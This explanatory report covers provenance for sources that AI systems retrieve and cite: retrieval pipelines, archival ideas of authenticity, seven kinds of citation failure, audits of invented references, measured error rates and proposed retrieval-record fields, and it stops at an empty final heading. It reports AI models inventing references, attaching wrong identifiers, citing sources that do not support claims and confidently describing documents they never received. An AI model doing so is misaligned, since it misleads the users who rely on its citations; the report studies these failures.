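# Provenance Standards for the Sources AI Systems Retrieve and Cite

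## How AI systems retrieve and cite, and what archivists mean by provenance

Provenance standards for AI citations are rules for recording where an AI system found each source it cites and what happened to it on its way into the answer. Chatbots and research tools built on large language models (programs that generate text from patterns learned in training) now routinely search the web, read some of what they find and attach links to what they write. Archivists have worked for about two centuries on the related problem of how someone who wasn't present when a document was created can judge what it is and whether anyone has changed it since. Librarians and standards bodies have recently begun applying archival ideas to AI, though some of those ideas fit better than others.

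Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a sample response about the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives one result, Shannon's Wikipedia article, and answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation consists of the article's address, its title and a short excerpt. The excerpt gives Shannon's full name, his dates of birth and death and a list of professions, and it breaks off mid-word because the tool caps excerpts at 150 characters. It confirms the birth date but does not mention Petoskey.

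The birthplace may well appear further down in the article, and anyone can click through to look, but they will see the article as it reads that day. The developer receives the text the model read only in encrypted form, with the date of the page's last update but no revision number. To trust this answer without taking anyone's word for it, a reader would need the passage behind "Petoskey", the version of the article it came from, and some reason to believe that nothing had cut or changed the passage between Wikipedia's servers and the model. Nobody would bother with this for Shannon's birthplace, but they might for a drug dose or a court ruling.

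### From question to citation

The details differ between companies, but a citation usually comes about in something like seven steps.

1. The model reads the user's question and, if a search looks useful, writes one or more queries. Google, whose Gemini models work this way, bills developers by the query, and one question can set off several.
2. A search engine matches the queries against its index and returns a ranked list of addresses and titles, often with snippets.
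3. The system fetches some of the pages. OpenAI reports three separate actions to developers at this stage: running a search, opening a page, and looking for something within a page. A setting determines whether the system goes to the live web or only to copies that OpenAI has already cached or indexed.
4. Software cuts long documents into passages and selects the ones that best match the query.
5. The selected passages go into the context, meaning the text the model has in front of it when it writes an answer. Newer versions of the tool from Anthropic add a filter before this point. The model writes and runs a short program that throws out irrelevant results, so part of what the search returned never reaches the context.
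6. The model writes the answer, drawing on the context and on what it learned in training.
7. A citation marker ties a stretch of the answer to a source. In the version from Google, the marker records the character positions where the stretch begins and ends. In a sample answer on the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence points to Al Jazeera and the second to UEFA.

A page can pass through most of these steps without appearing in the answer. OpenAI tells developers that models often consult more sources than they cite.

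Researchers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation: a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model as material for its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and built a version simple enough to follow in full. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut it into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk z into a list of numbers, d(z), and another turned the question x into a list of the same length, q(x). The probability of retrieving a chunk, p(z|x), was proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), so the chunks whose numbers lined up best with the question's came out on top. The software then joined each of the top k chunks to the question, and a language model worked out how likely each possible answer y was given that chunk. In one of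 their two variants the overall probability of an answer was

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the top k chunks.

Several chunks contribute to the answer at once, each in proportion to how well it matches the question. The method supplies this evidence but does not single out one chunk as the source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, observes that standard retrieval-augmented generation has no built-in attribution, so developers have to add a mechanism that links the text back to the documents.

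Lewis and colleagues also separated the searchable index from the model's parametric memory, which is what the model can state from its training without reading a document. An answer can draw on both. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. When it generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved document had the most influence at the word "Sun" and then lost that influence, apparently because the model could finish the title from memory. That model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and larger models have far more in memory to draw on. So a system can cite a retrieved passage for a sentence that the passage contributed little to.

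Without retrieval, a model can only write references from parametric memory. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, with volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, although the journal does, as do marketing researchers called Chitturi and Raghunathan and a well-known paper whose title begins "RFM and CLV". Niimi suggests that the model merged several real entries into one plausible one.

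Niimi then had the model produce 100 references on computer-science topics and checked each by hand. Among those that matched a real paper, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced them almost word for word. The study tested one model, now well behind the frontier, in one field, and the prompt demanded bare data with no explanations, which probably encouraged guessing. Still, the results suggest that when a model cites from memory, with no retrieval that a reader could inspect, the same process produces both correct and invented references.

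Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Todd Carpenter, who directs the US standards body NISO, compares this to a writer who makes up a claim about vitamins and measles, then searches the internet for a paper to cite and perhaps never reads it (The Scholarly Kitchen, an academic publishing blog, June 2026). Adding citations afterwards can work better than this comparison implies. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with citing while writing, using the same datasets for both. On FEVER, where the task is to match claims with evidence from Wikipedia, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited, while adding citations afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. Human judges also found the answers with later citations better supported on average, 78% against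 69%. The experiments mostly used a small model from 2024, and the gap may differ with current models.

However, a search run after a sentence is written can find a page that supports it but not the sentence's origin, because the sentence did not come from that page. Another technique that *C²-Cite* (2026) classes as post-hoc attribution comes closer to finding the origin. It examines signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, for evidence of which material the model drew on, and it takes extra computing time.

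### What archivists mean by provenance

Archives keep the records that one person or organisation created together and separate from everyone else's, whereas libraries shelve books by subject. French and Dutch archivists developed this rule in the nineteenth century. It is called the principle of provenance, or *respect des fonds*, a fonds being the whole body of records from one creator. Under a companion rule, respect for original order, archivists leave the files in the creator's arrangement. Both rules rest on the idea that a record makes sense only in the setting that produced it. For example, a letter is easier to understand, and a forged one easier to detect, when it is kept with the letter it answers.

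Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a working group led by the Library of Congress, trace the link between authenticity and custody back to these principles. They rely mainly on Hilary Jenkinson, the English archivist whose manual first appeared in 1922. Jenkinson held that archives deserve trust partly because of what happens to them after they are created. Officials keep them for their own business and pass them on to their successors, which leaves them, in a phrase Murray and Sternfeld quote, "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with". The argument depends on a chain of custody, an unbroken account of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. If a bundle of letters spent ten years in an unknown dealer's attic, there is less reason to presume it is authentic, even if nobody can point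 to an altered page.

Digital records challenge this reasoning because anyone with access can change a file without leaving a mark. In the 1990s, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti returned to the underlying concepts. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), she separated the two qualities and warned against stressing one at the expense of the other. Reliability concerns how a record is made. Duranti and Corinne Rogers, in a 2012 article excerpted in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, define it as a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact, which rests on the author's competence, the record's completeness and the controls on its creation. Authenticity concerns what happens to the record afterwards. A passage in the old glossary of the Society of American Archivists (SAA) ties it to a document's transmission and to the history of its custody "over time and space". Accuracy,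 meaning whether the content is correct, is a third quality.

Suppose a clerk writes the wrong date on a birth certificate. The certificate is authentic, because it is the document it purports to be and nobody has altered it. It is also inaccurate, and it is unreliable if the office had no procedure for catching such errors. InterPARES Trust's term *trustworthiness* covers all three qualities, but Murray and Sternfeld write that trust in a source's authenticity does not extend to the truth of what it contains.

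Duranti went on to lead InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, whose definition of authenticity is the most useful one for AI citations. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity covers the attributes that distinguish a record from all others: who wrote it, who sent and received it, the relevant dates, the business it belonged to, and its links to related records. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects, even if some of its bits have changed. An authentic copy of an email may contain only the text, as long as the names, date and message are intact, but a copy of a map has to keep its colours.

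The same document reports InterPARES's finding that a record's authenticity is at risk whenever someone transmits it between people or systems, or stores it and later replaces the software that reads it. Even saving and reopening a file carries this risk. Archives that want to vouch for their copies therefore have to show unbroken custody and security controls, and to document how and when they made each copy.

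The everyday words around citation also need to be distinguished. Carpenter offers dictionary definitions and applies them to Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Saying that Newton made the remark is attribution, which ascribes words to a person. Adding that he made it in a 1675 letter to Robert Hooke refers to the source, the firsthand document, but does not tell readers where to find it. A formal reference does, by pointing to page 416 of the first volume of Newton's published correspondence. A citation is a quotation from a work or a reference to it, especially in scholarly writing. Provenance is the origin of a thing and the history of how it came down to us. The remark's provenance goes further back than Newton's letter, because versions of the phrase date from the twelfth century. An AI answer can get the attribution right and the reference wrong, or give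 a correct reference to a work that had no part in producing the answer.

### Three questions for a citation

The archival ideas translate into three questions about any source that an AI system cites.

In the Shannon example, the address of a Wikipedia article only partly shows where the birthplace came from. Wikipedia's editors took it from another source, and an archivist would want to trace it back at least that far.

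Whether a retrieved article is what it appears to be depends on its identity and integrity. Identity here means the exact version of the article, and integrity means that the passage reached the model whole. If anyone can edit the page, its title and address are weak evidence of which version the model retrieved. A 150-character excerpt is also weak evidence that the passage arrived whole.

The text passed through Wikipedia's servers, the search provider and its index, the software that cut the page into passages, possibly a filtering program that the model had just written, and then the model itself. Each could drop a qualification or serve an old copy, usually with no bad intent. InterPARES was worried about these boundaries between systems, and a web search crosses several of them in a few seconds.

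Two tools from cryptography help with the second question. A content hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so two people whose hashes match can assume they have the same file. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes for a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that the data has not changed since.

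Neither a signature nor a hash settles whether a record is authentic. According to InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria*, signatures can support a declaration that a record is authentic but cannot establish its identity and integrity over the long term. A hash is too strict because it detects any change in a file's bits, whereas integrity in InterPARES's sense depends on the record's meaning. If a news site swaps an advertisement, a newly saved copy of the page will have a different hash even though the article's text is the same.

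### Where the analogy strains

An archive holds the letter, controls who handles it, and can produce it on request. An AI system that answers a question about Shannon receives a temporary copy of a web page and uses part of it for a few seconds. The original page stays on Wikipedia, where editors may rewrite it the same afternoon.

Digital archives, like AI systems, rely on copies. According to InterPARES, nobody can preserve an electronic record as a stored physical object, only the ability to reproduce it. The project's *Research Questions and Findings of the Authenticity Task Force* lists making authentic copies as the only way to preserve such records over the long term. But someone at the archive answers for each copy and records its date, the person responsible, its relation to what was copied, and anything lost in copying. InterPARES also ranks copies, from one identical to the original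 down to a "simple copy", which reproduces the content but not the form. A passage in a model's context is at best a simple copy of part of a document, and normally nobody attests to it.

A web page is a poor match for what archivists call a record. InterPARES requires a record to have a fixed form, stable content, an identifiable context and a bond with the other records of the same activity. It also describes records as documents that someone makes or receives in the course of practical activity and then sets aside. A search query stored with the page it returned fits that description fairly well. The archival rules therefore apply more directly to what an AI company keeps about its retrievals than to the pages it retrieves.

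According to InterPARES, a trusted custodian must demonstrate that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them. A company that holds the only log of its own product's errors will find this hard to demonstrate.

The analogy fails for training, as opposed to retrieval. Lo (2026), in *Memory Without Origin*, argues that once a developer trains a model on archival material, the knowledge circulates without its origin. A retrieval system keeps the chain intact, in Lo's account, because the institution knows which items the system retrieved and can cite or withdraw them. Lo runs the University of Virginia's libraries and is thinking of collections whose index a library can control. On the open web, a page's publisher has no such control, and the chain is only as reliable as the AI company's records. NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust,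 and Assessment* (2026), a letter by Carpenter, makes the same distinction. It treats attribution of specific facts as out of reach for base models, but says retrieval-augmented systems can retain source information.

Some archivists object to Jenkinson's custodial view, in which the archivist is a neutral guardian. Terry Cook, in a 2013 account of how the profession had changed, described archivists as people who also select and interpret records, and so help shape what a society remembers. Verne Harris, writing about the government archives of apartheid South Africa, called the surviving record a sliver, because officials had destroyed some records and archivists had declined to keep others. Perfect custody of such a record would establish that nobody had tampered with it, but would not reveal whose papers were never included.

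Others want provenance to include the communities a record came from. Tom Nesmith's example is a journal that Johann Steinbruck, a fur trader employed by the North West Company, kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A strict custodial account would name Steinbruck, the company, and the journal's later holders. Nesmith's "societal provenance" adds the Aboriginal practice of writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the relations between the two peoples at the time, and the editors and translators who helped turn the journal into a coffee-table book in 1999. Joel Wurl has similarly argued for treating ethnicity as provenance.

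The narrower account is more practical because another person, or a program, can check a list of holders and dates, while a description of a record's circumstances has no natural end. That makes it the better starting point for a standard that has to cover millions of automated citations, but it leaves out information some readers need. Lo argues from within the custodial tradition that archivists hold material in trust for donors and communities, often under conditions attached to it, and that the problem is most serious for oral histories. If an AI system cites a recorded interview, the repository's address and an intact copy would meet Jenkinson's standard, yet a reader may still want to know which community the speaker belonged to and on what terms the archive received the tape. A retrieval system could include that information with little extra work where a catalogue already has it,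 but for most web pages nobody has ever recorded it.

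## What can be wrong with a citation, and how often it is

In most documented failures of AI citation, the cited work either does not exist or says something different from the claim, which is a more basic problem than a missing community history. Seven kinds of failure need separate names because they call for different checks. A program that tests links will find a dead page but will pass a live page that has nothing to do with the claim. The three archival questions (where the source came from, whether it is what it appears to be, and who handled it on the way) cover most of these failures.

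### Seven kinds of failure

1. An invented source does not exist. One 2025 paper on computing education cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of a real conference's proceedings. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, could find no work with that title, and no article in those proceedings begins on page 36. Such a citation fails the question of provenance outright, since there is no origin to document.

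2. With a swapped identifier, the work exists but the number attached to it belongs to another one. The number is usually a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, or an entry number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes an AI agent that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine at about 91% and cited a PubMed number for it. The number leads to an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent even named the correct trial in its text. What failed was identity, one half of authenticity.

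3. An unread source never reached the model, although the answer implies that it did. A user might attach a scanned contract with no machine-readable text and get back a confident summary guessed from the file's name. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, published an essay on such cases that Claude wrote. According to the essay, OpenAI's o3 model confidently answered questions about images that testers had removed from the prompt 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 brought this down to 9%. Those figures are second-hand and concern images, so the rate for web pages could be quite different. The failure is one of custody, because the chain breaks before the text arrives.

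4. An unsupported claim cites a source that the system did read, but the passage does not back the claim. Suppose a trial tested a drug only in adults under 60, and an answer cites it for patients of all ages. The source can pass all three archival questions, because the fault lies in the answer. The exception is when software cut the age limit out of the passage before the model saw it, which makes this a failure of integrity too.

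5. An unused source supports the claim but had no part in producing it, as can happen when a system adds its citations after writing the answer. The page's own provenance may be in order, but the citation misstates the provenance of the claim. The reverse happens as well. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found claims in chatbot answers that rested on search results the answers did not cite.

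6. A changed source has been rewritten, taken down or retracted since the system read it. A rewritten page fails on authenticity, because its address no longer identifies the version that the system used. With a retracted paper the text may be intact, but the publisher no longer stands behind it, and people often miss the notice. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* counted an average of 4.3 citations per fake paper before retraction and 4.1 afterwards.

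7. A false source is wrong in itself, or relies on works that are fake or do not exist. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies five reviews that each cited at least five articles from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. A US federal rule cited one of those reviews in January 2023, when it added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. An AI system could fetch that review from its publisher, quote it faithfully and satisfy every archival test. Like the misdated birth certificate, the review is authentic but not accurate.

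One citation can fail in more than one way. For example, an invented source may carry a real identifier. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. It supplied DOIs for 33 works it had made up, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. How an auditor classifies a case also depends on how far the auditor reads. Jeong counts the vaccine example among citations that do not support their claims, because anyone who follows the link sees only an irrelevant article.

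People also make citation errors, and databases contain errors too. Denny and colleagues examined by hand 828 references whose author lists disagreed with the official records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and ACM's data was wrong. Where the reference's author list was wrong, the most common mistake was omitting an author, which people were already doing long before chatbots existed.

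### Invented references in published papers

Auditors have checked for invented sources far more often than for other failures, mainly because software can look up a title. The largest count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth is a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

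Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then set aside references to non-academic sources, and a second search with cleaned-up titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the software searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted those that had a clear record there or were consistently cited by several papers. The last rule is lenient because an invented reference that has spread to several papers could pass.

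Failing to find a reference's title in a database does not prove that the reference is invented, because databases have gaps and software misreads PDFs. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the unmatched references in excess of the normal level of error, without judging individual ones. They based that level on the fairly stable unmatched rate before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. If the trend held until the end of the year, the four collections took in an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated total for August were in PubMed Central, which has a low rate but a very large number of references.

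Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references have no match grew by only 0.1 percentage points over the period, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 points. A handful of careless authors therefore cannot account for most of the increase. AI use probably does, since arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. When invented references name real researchers, those researchers have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits Niimi's finding that a model memorizes well-cited work best.

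Screening removes only a minority of invented references. Papers that arXiv's moderators reject have a higher rate of them, 2.2% by August 2025, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still pass moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

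All of these figures describe submitted papers. They are a poor guide to what AI systems produce, because authors delete some of the invented references and add others from their own reading. The rate in papers is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of references that came from AI, the share of those that the AI invented, and the share of the inventions that the author failed to remove. Suppose AI tools invent one reference in ten and authors remove half of the inventions. The 0.39% on arXiv would then mean that about 8% of all references came from AI. If the tools invent only one in fifty and authors still remove half, the same rate would mean 39%, and the audit data are consistent with either case.

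It also cannot show which model an author used, or whether the model searched the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the acceleration in 2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. If so, retrieval may not solve the problem.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. The totals appear in *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, an account by a co-author's institution, the University of Eastern Finland. The team checked 97.1 million references in open-access articles that PubMed Central published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles at the time of the audit.

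The share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits agree on the timing but differ widely on the amount. Topaz's team found 4,046 cases in just over three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number. It flagged a reference only if the number's record did not match and no major database contained the title. About 28 million references had no such number, so the audit could not count any invented ones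 among them. The magazine Practical Neurology points out that Topaz's team also estimated how many cases it had flagged correctly but not how many it had missed.

The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues assumes that ordinary mismatches have stayed at their pre-2023 level, so if authors now cite more works that the databases do not index, it would count some of those as invented. Neither audit establishes the cause of any particular case. The *Lancet* letter mentions paper mills and deliberate misconduct as well as careless use of AI.

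Audits of conferences are smaller, but people checked the suspicious references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conference series on language technology. They found 20 papers with at least one bad reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.6% of that year's papers. They counted both invented sources and references that resemble a real paper but get at least two key details wrong. They warn that authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI themselves. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 invented references in papers from computing education's Technical Symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained one. Badalova and Mayr report that the final checks for ACL 2026, the next conference in one of the series Sakai and colleagues studied, found citations to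 non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

### Error rates of current AI systems

Some studies test the systems directly, without a human author involved. Early results were poor. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tallied six studies in which ChatGPT invented 51% of 732 references. In 2025, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 19.9%, but they tested only 176 references and in a different field.

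The broadest recent test, also from Topaz's group, is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The group removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search, in April and July 2026. Overall, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that was not in any of four databases, but that average includes some old and very small models. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

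Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13.0%. The task may have been unusually hard, because fifty of the passages contained an invented reference when they were published, and for some of those there may be no obvious real paper to cite.

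Even when the models named real papers, the details were often wrong. GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but the journal, year and authors were all correct in only 48.1%. The models' most common mistake was to get the first author right and make up the others. Some responses gave a different paper's identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

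In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (October 2026), Mobini, Algaba and Ginis gave that model an easier task. They asked it, again without search, for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, so it could pick familiar works. Software matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort, and 84.8% at high effort, a setting that lets the model work longer before it answers. The software found no acceptable match for 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort, and the rest were possible matches. These figures are only a rough guide to how many references GPT-5.5 invented, because a work can exist even if the software fails to match it.

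In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Pro 5.5 returned 44 papers for one physics project and made no errors in the references. Because the sample is small, this result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

Web search should reduce the number of invented citations, provided the system searches. Amani and colleagues collected chat histories donated by 613 users and found that ChatGPT had searched the web in only about 6% of its replies, although the share was rising. When they sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through the developers' APIs, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Error rates without search therefore still matter for a large share of what people read, and users may not notice whether an answer used search.

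AI systems that could search the web still invented some links in 2024 and 2025. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Most of those pages probably never existed, but some may have been real pages that the archive missed. The deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, and another 6.6% of its links were to real pages that had disappeared but were archived.

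Newer agents with specialised search tools rarely invent identifiers. In June 2026 Jeong reported on GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The models answered biomedical questions with access to ten research databases, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations had identifiers that did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals by overloaded servers as missing records. Most of GLM-5.1's invented identifiers were clinical trial numbers it supplied from memory, despite having tools to look them up.

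Lack of support was a much bigger problem. A language model that read the titles and abstracts classified 15.9% of the citations that led to a real record as not supporting the claim. A model from another developer classified 10.6% that way. People without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer, and Jeong has not yet had experts check the results. The rate may be similar for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) mentions a study of non-medical searches in which the cited sources did not support 11% of claims.

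Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, report much worse results for research agents on the open web. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Here are eight of the models, all from the leading US developers.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
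|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The test does not cover the stronger models these developers have since released. The scoring was strict. A citation failed if the facts were absent from the page or the judge was uncertain, and a link at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Jeong's 15.9% leaves out citations with partial support. Only 37.4% of the citations in that study fully supported their claims, so the two studies are closer on a strict standard than their headline figures suggest.

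The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on how much text the judge reads. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), checking only the opening part of a cited passage inflates that rate severalfold. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters for the topic test. If the judge that checked facts read the same shortened text, the true support rates are higher than those in the table.

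Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as they increased the number of times an agent could use its tools from 2 to 150. The share of citations whose facts were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. The scoring rule could also account for part of the drop, if longer research leads to longer passages between links.

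## What a retrieval record should contain

Someone who has only a finished answer and its links cannot tell whether the model mixed up several pages, as Onweller and colleagues suspect, or never received the passage it needed. A retrieval record stores what the system requested, received, read and cited, so an auditor can find the step where a citation went wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether drug A, a treatment for high blood pressure, would help a 70-year-old relative. The system searches the web, fetches the report of a clinical trial, and answers that the drug lowers systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by about 7 mmHg. The citation leads to the right article and the number is correct, but the answer omits that the trial enrolled only adults under 60.

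### The fields

The record starts with the query, the search text the model wrote, which can differ a lot from what the user typed. If the user gave a relative's age but the model searched only for "drug A blood pressure trial", the search may have missed studies of older patients. The query often explains why a system used a poor source, though it rarely proves that a citation is wrong.

The record needs both the address the system requested and the address it finally reached. Many sites redirect dead links to their home page, so a program that only checks whether something loads will accept a dead link or an invented address on those sites. Comparing the two addresses exposes both problems.

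The time of the request matters when a source has changed. If a journal retracted an article on Tuesday, an answer from Friday should reflect the retraction, but an answer from Monday could not have. A system that reads a cached copy should log both when it made the copy and when the model read it.

The record should also include the fetch status, starting with the code that web servers send with every response. A 404 means the server can't find the page, and a 503 means it is temporarily unable to answer. Recording the code prevents auditors from confusing the two, which happened in Jeong's first count. A fetch can also succeed without giving the model anything to read, as when a scanned contract downloads but yields no text. The status should therefore include the number of characters the software extracted, since a zero means the model had no text to read.

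Three fields establish which work the system received: a persistent identifier such as a DOI, the title and authors, and the version. All three should come from the document or its publisher, never from the model's answer, so that an auditor can compare them with the answer and catch a swapped identifier. The version might be a preprint, a version of record or a numbered revision of a Wikipedia article. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends citing the specific version the system used, or at least telling users when a source has since been updated.

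A content hash identifies the exact text that was retrieved. A new advertisement can change a web page's hash, so it makes sense to store a second hash of the extracted article text alone. The second hash is useful only if the checker extracts the text the same way, so the record must also name the extraction software.

The record should also contain three fields for each passage. The first is the passage's location, given as character positions in the extracted text or as a page and section, so that readers can find the words that should support the claim. The second is a yes-or-no entry for whether the passage entered the context, which lets readers identify unread sources and qualifications that the software cut. The third records which part of the answer the passage is tied to. FINOS treats this connection between retrieved chunks and output as essential to accurate citation. With it,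 Onweller and colleagues would have known which sentences each cited link was meant to support.

Finally, the record should give the versions of the model and the software around it, including the search engine, the program that splits pages and any filter. If one of them is faulty, an auditor can then look for other answers with the same fault. When the model writes its own filter, as in Anthropic's newer tools, the filter has no version number, so the record has to include its code. Outsiders may also have reason to doubt the reported versions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, counts a company lying about which model it has deployed as a threat to oversight.

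A retrieval record can expose a source that the model invented from memory, because the record will have no fetch, hash or passage for it. A real source that makes false claims can still have a flawless record. Sources that were cited but not used are harder to detect. If a passage never entered the context, the record can rule it out as an influence on the answer's wording, but if it did enter, the record can't show whether it had any effect.

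### Returned, read, cited and shown

The record should log four events separately for each passage: a search or fetch returned it, the software placed it in the context, the answer cited it, and the user saw it. A single list of "sources" would be simpler, but it would hide the mismatches between these events that reveal several of the failures.

If an answer cites a passage that never entered the context, either the model didn't read the source or software added the citation after the model had finished writing. An uncited passage in the context may also be the real basis for a claim, as Amani and colleagues found in chatbot answers. In the drug A case, the age limit could have been in the fetched text but been lost before the model wrote anything.

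The sources users see can differ from the sources the answer cites. An app may display an article in a sidebar even though no sentence in the answer refers to it, and people will reasonably assume that the answer is based on it. A voice assistant may read out an answer without its citations.

In a long conversation, a page that the system fetched for the user's first question may still be in the model's context when the user asks a fifth, so the log for the fifth answer should list it again. Some agents condense earlier pages into notes to save space, in which case the record should show that the model had the notes and not the original wording.

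### A worked record

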